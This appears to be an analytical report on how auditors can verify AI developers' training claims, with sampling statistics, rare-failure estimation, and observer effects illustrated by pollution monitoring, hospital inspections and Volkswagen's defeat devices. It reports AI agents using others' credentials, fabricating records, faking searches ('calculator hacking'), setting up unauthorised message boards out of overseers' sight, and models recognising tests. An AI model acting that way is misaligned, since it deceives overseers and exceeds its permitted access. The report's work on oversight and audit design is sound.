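With a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor does not have to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then runs a calculation on those weights and produces a proof that it did so correctly. The auditor can check the proof in much less time than the calculation took, and learns only that the stated result is true. The method relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard for the developer to solve. The auditor also needs some other way to confirm that the committed weights belong to the model being audited.

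Producing the proofs for training takes a very long time. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for earlier systems, including Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image model with about 10 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained their main test model, which was 12 times as large, for 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's rate for the smaller model, proving that many steps would take about six months.

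Proofs of training are faster to produce when the developer trains fewer weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Proving one step took 17 to 31 seconds, depending on how many weights were added, so 10,000 steps would take about two days at the faster rate. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop.

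Liang and colleagues made proofs much faster by leaving out the training history. The developer seals the checkpoint, the auditor chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the sealed model predicts it. The developer cannot tune the model to the test because it has to seal the weights before it sees the text. They estimate that a proof for a text of 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They reached these estimates by measuring parts of the calculation separately on artificial numbers and adding up the times. The proof also applies to a rounded copy of the weights. An auditor could use it to verify a test score without the developer exposing the model, but it would not show what the model was trained on.

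### Which claims about training can an auditor support?

Suppose a developer says, "We trained this model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the dataset we described. Customers use the final checkpoint, and we have trained no larger model."

The checkpoint's identity is the easiest part to check. If the developer committed to a hash when training ended, the auditor can compare it with the hash of the model in the product, and attestation can extend the check to each answer a customer receives. The auditor can calculate the size of the run from the model's design and the amount of data, and use re-run segments to confirm those figures. The same segments support the claim about the dataset, but only if the developer fixed the training data in advance, and they can't rule out small additions.

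The statement that there is no larger model is harder to support, because it concerns everything else the developer's chips did. To check it, an auditor needs a complete list of the chips, a good estimate of utilisation and evidence that the declared work is genuine. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out significant deception at AAL-4, the highest level, but in January 2026 they considered neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet. Until such audits exist, an auditor would have to report at least part of the statement as the developer's representation.

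None of these methods can explain why a model behaves as it does. A verified record of OpenAI's training, including the code that prepared material for the graders, could have shown an auditor that the graders saw the chains of thought, but not whether this taught the models to leave things out. OpenAI's own analysis found no clear sign that it did, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis. A more direct test would be to train the same model again without the mistake and compare the two, but this requires another training run, and may require several to separate the effect from chance.

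The record also doesn't show the developer's intent. A dataset full of software flaws and working attacks could come from a team building a hacking tool or from one teaching a model to find and repair the flaws. The hashes, checkpoints and compute total could be identical in both cases. An auditor has to ask the people who chose the data why they chose it, and read what they wrote to one another at the time.

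## How much can a sampled audit miss?

An auditor who re-runs ten segments of a training run, or reads 1,000 transcripts out of a million, has to judge the rest from that sample. If the auditor finds no problem, there may be none, or it may be too rare to have appeared in the sample. If the sample is fair, the auditor can calculate how rare it would have to be.

### Finding nothing in n samples

Let f be the share of transcripts that contain a problem. A transcript drawn at random is free of it with probability 1 − f, and n independent draws are all free of it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The detection probability, which is the chance of finding at least one instance, is therefore

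1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 1,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, not 100%, because some samples of that size contain two or three cases and others contain none. With 3,000 conversations, the chance rises to 95%.

The auditor also has to recognise the problem. If a reviewer spots an instance with probability s, the detection probability becomes 1 − (1 − fs)ⁿ. With s at 50%, reading 3,000 conversations gives a 78% chance of detection, and getting back to 95% takes 6,000. This assumes that every instance is equally hard to spot. If an AI reviewer always overlooks one kind of deception, s is zero for that kind and the reviewer will miss it at any sample size.

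An auditor who finds nothing can use the same formula to put an upper bound on f. Setting (1 − f)ⁿ to 5% and solving for f gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. *CPUNeSy* (2026), a paper on logical reasoning with language models, uses the exact form for a test with no errors in 233 items. The exact bound is 1.28%, and the rule of three gives 1.29%. If the auditor sometimes fails to recognize a problem in the sample, the bound rises to about 3/(ns).

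If an audit samples 3,000 conversations and finds no problem, the problem could still occur in one conversation out of 1,000. On a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 1,000 cases a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at this volume even a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

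### Short lists and incomplete lists

A developer may have millions of transcripts but only a few hundred training runs. If one run among 200 is bad and the auditor checks 20 at random, the chance of finding it is 20/200, or 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have to check 190 runs. Widespread problems are much easier to find. If ten of the 200 runs were bad, checking 20 would give a 66% chance of finding at least one.

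All of this assumes that the bad run is on the list. If it isn't, the auditor won't find it even by checking all 200 runs. The completeness of this list, called the sampling frame, matters more than the size of the sample, because a larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for omissions. If the developer actually had 220 runs and left 20 off the list by accident, the bad run is probably still on it, but if somebody wanted to hide the bad run, it is probably among the missing 20.

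The rule of three also applies only to the items on the list from which the sample was drawn. The first transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators last summer held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, so even a perfect reading of them would have left the rest unexamined.

Sampling frames are often incomplete for ordinary reasons. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of predicting how a new model will behave after release, for which OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, business customers, outside software and the coding agent Codex. Some of these exclusions protect privacy and others reflect technical limits. An auditor who drew ten times as many conversations from the same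 frame would still learn nothing about how Codex behaves. Monitoring records can have similar gaps. When the outside test described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) began in July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover its reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since extended it to every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor can check a sampling frame against a second record, as the investigators at OpenAI did with the agents' message board. For example, the auditor could pick 50 large jobs from the data centre's scheduling records and look for each one on the developer's list of training runs. If three are missing, the list is incomplete, and the auditor can begin by asking why those three were left out.

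### Predictable samples and similar items

Random sampling protects an auditor only if the developer cannot guess what the auditor will pick. If a company knows that the auditor always reads the logs from the first Monday of the month, it can be more careful on those Mondays. The problem is then rarer in the sample than elsewhere, and the formula's result applies only to those Mondays, not to the logs as a whole.

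Before the auditor draws a sample, the developer should commit to a complete list of items and their contents, as in the scheme for re-running training. Otherwise, if the auditor announces the selection on Monday and collects the files on Friday, the company has four days to alter them. The auditor should then draw the sample using a random number that neither side controls, which some election auditors produce by rolling dice in public.

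The formula also requires the items to be independent. Suppose an auditor asks a model 30 questions 100 times each, collecting 3,000 answers. If the problem appears at random in one answer out of 1,000, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing it. If instead one question out of 1,000 always triggers the problem and the others never do, the overall frequency is the same. But the auditor has effectively tested only 30 items, so the chance of detection falls to 3%.

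Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so even many answers to one wording are a poor guide to how the model will answer another. Asking each question only once can also miss harmful answers. When they gave 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer if they took only the model's most likely answer to each, but 74% produced at least one if they took 10,000 answers to each.

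### When the developer chooses where to cheat

So far, f has been a fixed number, but a developer that intends to break a rule can choose where to do it, and will prefer places the auditor is unlikely to look. Game theorists study this situation with inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys applications in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance, and treats the general problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims first to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

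Suppose a developer has done 20 large training runs and 180 small ones, and is supposed to test the model from each run for safety. Skipping the test saves $4 million on a large run and $0.5 million on a small one. A developer that is caught skipping a test loses $8 million overall. The auditor can check 20 runs and always notices if a test is missing from one of them.

Let g be the developer's gain from skipping a test, L the loss if caught, and p the chance that the auditor checks that run. The expected gain from skipping is (1 − p)g − pL, which is negative when p is above g/(g + L). To deter cheating, the auditor therefore has to check each large run with probability above 33% and each small run with probability above 6%.

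| Auditor's rule | Chance of checking a large run | Chance of checking a small run | Expected gain from cheating on a large run | Expected gain from cheating on a small run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any 20 runs at random | 10% | 10% | +$2.8 million | −$0.35 million |
| All 20 large runs | 100% | 0% | −$8 million | +$0.5 million |
| 8 large and 12 small runs at random | 40% | 6.7% | −$0.8 million | −$0.07 million |

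The developer benefits from cheating on the large runs if the auditor ignores risk, and can safely cheat on the small ones if the auditor checks only the riskiest runs. With the same 20 checks, the mixed rule leaves the developer nothing to gain from either. The auditor can publish this rule as long as the developer cannot learn which runs will be drawn.

The result depends heavily on the penalty, and also on how often the auditor notices missing tests. If getting caught cost the developer only $0.5 million, the auditor would have to check 89% of the large runs to deter cheating on them. If the auditor noticed only half of the missing tests, cheating on a large run under the mixed rule would again earn the developer $1.6 million on average.

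Where honest mistakes occur doesn't depend on where the auditor looks, so an auditor who is mainly worried about mistakes can concentrate on the runs where they are most likely or would do most harm. But a sample selected by risk does not show how common a problem is overall. Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting whether disallowed content, such as harassment, would become more or less common with a new model. One used difficult prompts, chosen because they had caused trouble before. The other took a random sample of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the right direction 12 times and the difficult prompts did so 7 times.

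A targeted search is better for finding failures that a random sample would probably miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. To provoke them, OpenAI has AI agents vary tasks and environments, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. An auditor needs both methods and should report their results separately, because the number of failures found in a targeted search doesn't indicate how often they occur in routine traffic, while a random sample can be used to estimate this.

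### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur without waiting for them to happen.

A prompt that produced a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance for each prompt in a small test set, then extrapolate from the riskiest prompts to estimate the highest chance in a larger set. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of eliciting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further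 tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tested its method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, with prompts that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is coming, but not to show that a rate is just below a limit. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set, and they assumed that the new prompts would be of the same kind. That assumption would fail if attackers changed their approach after release. The most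 efficient way to measure such small chances needs token probabilities, so an auditor with only black-box access would have to sample many responses to each prompt.

Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a single prompt is to produce a harmful answer by altering the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect those answers and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model is 2,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/2,000 of a case. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need if they repeatedly sampled the original model. The method works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. It also requires white-box access, which outside auditors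 of closed models rarely get.

Both methods require the auditor to know what kind of failure to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A classic estimate of this chance is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If five kinds of failure each appear once in 1,000 transcripts, the chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is about 0.5%.

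Testers tend to recalculate the estimated chance of a new kind of failure as they go and stop when it looks low enough, so they may stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues calculate an upper limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it. They imagine a gambler who bets that the chance has fallen below, say, 1%. If it has not, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20. If the gambler reaches that multiple, the tester can stop and conclude that the chance is below 1%. The basic method needs independent samples of the tasks that users will bring, though extensions allow for known differences in the tasks and for imperfect automatic labelling. The method also does not measure severity, so the remaining 1% could include anything from a minor formatting error to a catastrophe.

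Williams and colleagues set out to detect any new kind of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations. By the rule of three, a sample of that size could rule out anything more common than 1 in 233,000. They aimed only for about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. The audit found no new kinds. They had little evidence for the assumption about ten occurrences, because they had only one earlier example of a new misbehaviour to test the audit on.

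That example was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For GPT-5.4, the team's method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. That error is too large to be due to chance. Williams and colleagues attribute it mostly to differences between their test environment and the real product, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

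An outside auditor usually wouldn't have access to the company's conversations. The team also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An outsider could use such predictions to spot large differences between models, at least for ordinary chat, but nobody has shown that this works for agents.

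### A fair sample of the wrong thing

An auditor can draw a perfect sample and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, in which the auditor judges the whole company by one part.

The auditor may have examined the wrong system. In portfolio blindness, a well-controlled flagship product distracts the auditor from a riskier model elsewhere in the company, so the sampling frame contains only transcripts from the flagship.

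The system may also change after the test, even if the model's weights stay the same, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The developer might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some users' requests to a different model. An auditor who tests a version without internet access learns little about the version that gains access a week later.

In other cases, parts that are safe individually are unsafe in combination. A model might refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. Testing a single agent could not have revealed what hundreds of OpenAI's agents would do in July with a shared message board. Conversely, strong controls around a model can keep its risk low even if it behaves badly in isolation.

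Finally, an auditor may set the wrong scope. A company can protect its public service well while leaving its training computers or stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies.

A larger sample fixes none of these errors. The auditor first has to find out which systems exist, how they connect and who can change them, and then decide what to sample. If the auditor has time to examine only one product, the report should name the version and settings and draw no conclusion about the company as a whole.

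### How quickly findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, if there is a 10% chance each week that the developer makes a change that matters to the conclusion, at least one such change is more likely than not within seven weeks. An audit that takes three months to publish could therefore be out of date by the time it appears.

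Measured behaviour can shift quickly. In the conversations Williams and colleagues studied, the rate of hateful content rose from 17.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the rate also varied more while one model was in service than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model. If an auditor samples a single week, the results may therefore reflect that week's settings and users as much as the model.

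Brundage and colleagues propose different audit schedules for things that change at different speeds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as safety culture and decision procedures once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as the behaviour and settings of the public product.

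They also suggest attaching conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the product. If one of these changes materially, the auditor flags or downgrades the conclusion until someone has reviewed it. Financial auditors have thresholds for what counts as material, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a gain in ability, or how small a change to a filter, should trigger a new review. Auditors will spend their time on trivial updates if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a developer can make a series of small changes that together produce a very different system without triggering a review.

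## Does a company behave differently when auditors are present?

The most famous evidence that people behave differently when watched comes from the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils, and recorded how much the women produced. In the textbook version, output rose after every change, even when the engineers dimmed the lights, because the women responded to the attention. This became known as the Hawthorne effect.

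Nobody had formally analysed the Hawthorne lighting data, and most scholars thought they had been destroyed. In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, Levitt and List (2009) report finding the records in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and they call the textbook pattern "entirely fictional". Output jumped on days when the lighting changed, but the engineers made every change on a Monday, and output rose just as much on Mondays without a change. It also rose in two rooms after the engineers had stopped experimenting there.

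Levitt and List did find fainter signs of an effect. Output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them, but the difference disappeared under stricter controls for the room and the time of year. Izawa (2011) objected that they had glossed over critical details of the experiments. Even so, the Hawthorne data are a poor basis for assuming that observation always changes behaviour.

Later research gives a little more support. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure such effects, all but one in the health sciences. Twelve found a statistically significant effect. In the eight studies of people who were observed or knew that researchers were studying them, the combined odds ratio was 1.21. If half of a group of doctors normally follow a rule, that ratio means about 55% follow it under observation. The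 studies differed so much that this average may not apply to any particular setting. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that taking part in research can change behaviour, but that there is no single Hawthorne effect and little reliable knowledge of how large these changes are or what causes them.

### Six responses to an auditor

A company can respond to an audit in several ways, and only some of them make the audit misleading.

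| Response | Example at an AI developer | Effect on the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement | The company closes a gap in its monitoring and keeps it closed | Desirable: this is much of the point of an audit |
| Improvement only while watched | Staff follow the release checklist until the auditors leave | Useful while it lasts, but misleading about the rest of the year |
| Preparation of what the auditor will see | Managers rehearse interviews and tidy the files before a visit | Helpful if it organises real evidence, misleading if it covers gaps |
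| Built-in detection of tests | Software applies stricter safeguards to the auditor's account | Misleading, and repeating the test gives the same wrong answer |
| Reluctance to record or look | A team skips a test because it would have to disclose a bad result | Misleading, and the company itself knows less |
| Less candid staff | An engineer doesn't mention a test that went wrong | Misleading, and the auditor loses leads to other evidence |

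OpenAI extended its monitoring to reinforcement learning runs after outside testers had examined the system, and this looks like a lasting improvement. During a visit, though, an auditor can't easily tell lasting improvement from temporary good conduct, because both produce a completed checklist and the difference appears only after the auditor has left. The best measurements of temporary good conduct come from other fields, where researchers could also see what happened when nobody was inspecting.

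### Cleaner air one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, counties must keep fine particles in the air below national limits. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. Many monitoring sites sample the air only every sixth day, which costs about half as much as daily monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the sampling dates for the whole year in advance.

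*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data, which do not depend on the schedule, to compare the monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

Very little else follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause of the gap. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for hazardous pollutants that had no legal limit. He also followed 490 sites that shut down. After they closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days when the monitors would have been running.

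The gap was larger than average where the stakes were higher. It was over 7% when a county's particle reading for the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no gap when the air was far cleaner than the limit. An auditor might similarly expect an AI developer to temporarily improve its conduct the most when it is close to a threshold that would delay a release.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the response, since factories rarely had last month's readings. Cities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when monitoring was scheduled. That is about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he examined, so warnings can explain only part of the response. At sites that measured every third day, the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days was below 0.3% and could have been due to chance.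 More frequent monitoring may therefore remove most of the incentive to game the schedule, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of those sites too.

A monitor can also miss pollution because it isn't running. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou examined a monitor in Jersey City that officials were suspected of deliberately shutting down during a traffic jam in 2013. It took 33% fewer samples on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. The researchers then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. Equipment breaks down, so one missing reading proves little. They could detect the suspicious pattern only by comparing the gaps with the alerts, a separate record of when officials expected the air to be bad.

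### Fewer deaths during an inspection

The Joint Commission does much of the accrediting of American hospitals, and its inspectors arrive unannounced and stay for about a week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The data cover 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, with about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks and 1.46 million in the surrounding weeks.

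Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for patient differences, Barnett and colleagues estimated a reduction of 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval is 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%.

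If the estimate is right, being watched saved lives, and the only mistake would be to infer that hospitals perform this well all year. Death rates went back up after the inspectors left. The Joint Commission responded that hospitals should find out what they do differently during inspection weeks and do it all year, according to *Patient mortality drops during inspections* in Becker's Hospital Review.

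It is not clear what hospitals did differently during inspections. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in a common hospital infection or in the patient safety measures they checked. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article by Miller, reports that the researchers thought general vigilance might explain the lower death rate among patients admitted during inspections. An inspector who looked only at those safety measures would have concluded that the visit changed nothing.

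Hospitals can also prepare for surprise inspections. These come every 18 to 36 months, and AcademyHealth notes that hospitals now often train staff in "survey readiness". A hospital can't time that training for a particular week, but its staff know when inspectors are in the building. Unannounced visits therefore do more to limit preparation timed to the visit than to stop staff from behaving differently while they are watched.

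### The cars that recognised a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that automatically changed how they ran during an emissions test, so no one had to act differently during an inspection. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the length of the drive and the air pressure, according to an EPA notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the pollution controls fully on only when these readings matched the official test. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had such software, and some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

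Manufacturers had to retest cars after production, and the EPA retested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) explains that neither programme indicated a problem and that only non-standard testing could reveal the defeat devices. Regulators had reason to look for them, since they had caught several manufacturers using similar devices since the 1970s, including Volkswagen in 1973.

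The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned the non-standard test after seeing reports that European diesel cars passed their tests and then polluted far more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them over five routes in California, on highways, in cities and through hills. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW met the limit except on the hilly route.

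The same two Volkswagens then passed the standard test in a California state laboratory, so a fault in one of them could not explain the difference. Thompson and colleagues cautioned that three vehicles were too few to support conclusions about diesel cars in general. But this small sample was enough to raise the alarm, because the software was in every car of the affected models and had a very large effect. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem.

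The road tests did not establish that Volkswagen had cheated. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Daniel Carder says that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not have surprised the researchers, but a factor of 20 meant that the car was controlling its emissions differently. They did not know whether regulators had agreed to that. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the company admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators had demanded an explanation. Outsiders with a second measurement could show that something was wrong, but finding out why took an authority that could block sales or impose penalties.

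An AI model may also learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which is a separate problem from the company's own conduct.

### Why more audit data won't reveal the effect

Suppose that staff break a safety rule in a share r of cases when nobody is watching, and that a fraction f of those violations still happens when an auditor is present. The auditor then observes violations at the rate

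w = r × f

Suppose the auditor finds violations in 1% of cases. This observed rate, w, is the product of r, the violation rate when no auditor is present, and f, the fraction of those violations that still occur under observation. r could be 1% and f could be 1, in which case observation changes nothing. But r could also be 10% with f at 0.1, or 50% with f at 0.02. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of w but doesn't show how to divide it into r and f.

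Observer effects also make a clean result harder to interpret. If an auditor finds no violations in n random cases, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/n, at 95% confidence, on the violation rate under observation. If only a fraction f of violations still occur when auditors are present, the limit on the unobserved rate is about 3/(nf). With 3,000 clean cases, that limit is 0.1% if observation has no effect and 1% if it suppresses nine violations in ten. If observation suppresses all violations, a clean result is compatible with any unobserved rate.

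The auditor needs a second measure, u, of the same conduct when the company is not responding to observation. Then r is u, and f is w/u. For pollution levels in Zou's data, this ratio averaged about 0.98, and was about 0.93 or less when a county had just exceeded the limit. One of the Volkswagens emitted 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory and 0.26 during a drive of nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways, which gives a ratio of 0.06. Roads differ from laboratories in other ways, but even if those differences account for a fourfold increase in emissions, the ratio after correcting for them is only about 0.25.

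A second measure of violations, such as a surprise visit, can also mislead if the company changes its behavior in response. Suppose staff behave better as soon as they see an inspector, and commit violations at 10% of their usual rate during announced visits and 20% during surprise visits. Comparing the two would suggest that announcing an audit halves violations, but it would not show that both kinds of visit understate the usual rate by at least 80%.

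The timing of visits can also bias the comparison. If auditors visit mainly after something has gone wrong, a company's conduct may look worse during visits than between them, even if being observed improves it. Zou avoided this problem because the EPA had fixed the monitoring dates without regard to pollution on any particular day.

### Where a second measure could come from

Some of the best evidence of whether an AI developer behaves differently during an audit comes from records that machines produce continuously and staff can't easily edit. An auditor could compare the data centre's job records, or how often staff override a safety check, in the months before, during and after a visit. If overrides fall from 20 a week to 5 and return to 20 when the auditor leaves, the auditor has directly measured temporary good conduct. If they stay at 5, the improvement may have lasted, though another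 change at the company could also explain the lower number.

Records from before anyone expected an audit are useful for the same reason. The transcripts of OpenAI's agents covered events from before the company agreed to let investigators in. Staff could not change what the agents had already done, although the company still decided which records to hand over. Older records become less of a safeguard once audits are routine, because people then write every record knowing that an auditor may read it.

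To check a public product, an auditor can send the same requests from a declared account and from ordinary customer accounts that the company can't connect to the audit, then compare the responses. This is the closest equivalent to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. It would expose special treatment of the auditor's account, but it would not cover models that the company uses only internally.

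Outside organisations sometimes hold evidence by accident. Hugging Face had its own record of the July intrusion, and the edit history of a German wiki preserved messages that AI agents had left there. Such records are hard for a developer to stage, but they cover only conduct that reaches systems outside the company, so their absence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

None of these measures captures a conversation in which a manager persuades an engineer to drop an awkward test. Auditors usually learn about such conversations from someone who was there.

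### What staff feel able to say

In interviews, the investigators at OpenAI learned of one of their most important leads, the unauthorised message boards that models had been setting up since at least May. Whether people volunteer such information depends partly on what they think will happen to them afterwards.

OpenAI dismissed three employees around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as the technical contact for the outside team. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on safety. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them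 had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to the researcher. The dismissals came about a week later.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI instead accused her of reading an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to it for her work, and that the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

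OpenAI denies that it fired the three safety researchers for their views. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told KJZZ that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

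Outsiders can't settle this dispute from the public evidence. OpenAI has published no details of the violations, METR declined to comment, and some of the messages no longer exist. A company has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, and contact with an auditor doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. But the effect on later audits depends on what the remaining staff believe happened, and they have to guess which conversations are safe because the company's explanation was vague.

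Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Balesni said they also worried that the company would search their phones for such messages. CNBC reported that OpenAI disputed this characterisation. In The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Wang says she worries that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is going on. These are secondhand accounts from people in conflict with the company. They make it plausible that staff have become less candid, but nobody has published a survey of current staff that would show how much.

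Even a moderate loss of candor could matter. Suppose five engineers know about a problem and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If fear lowers each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one mentions it falls to 23%. Silence is fairly good evidence that there is no problem in the first case but almost no evidence in the second, and the auditor can't tell from the interviews alone which case applies. The calculation assumes that the engineers decide independently, but one frightening event can silence all of them.

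### Rules for talking to auditors

The terms of an audit can make it easier or harder for employees to speak candidly. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that formal conversations must also go on record. Under these terms, an engineer who wants to report a manager's mistake has no private way to discuss it in detail with Apollo.

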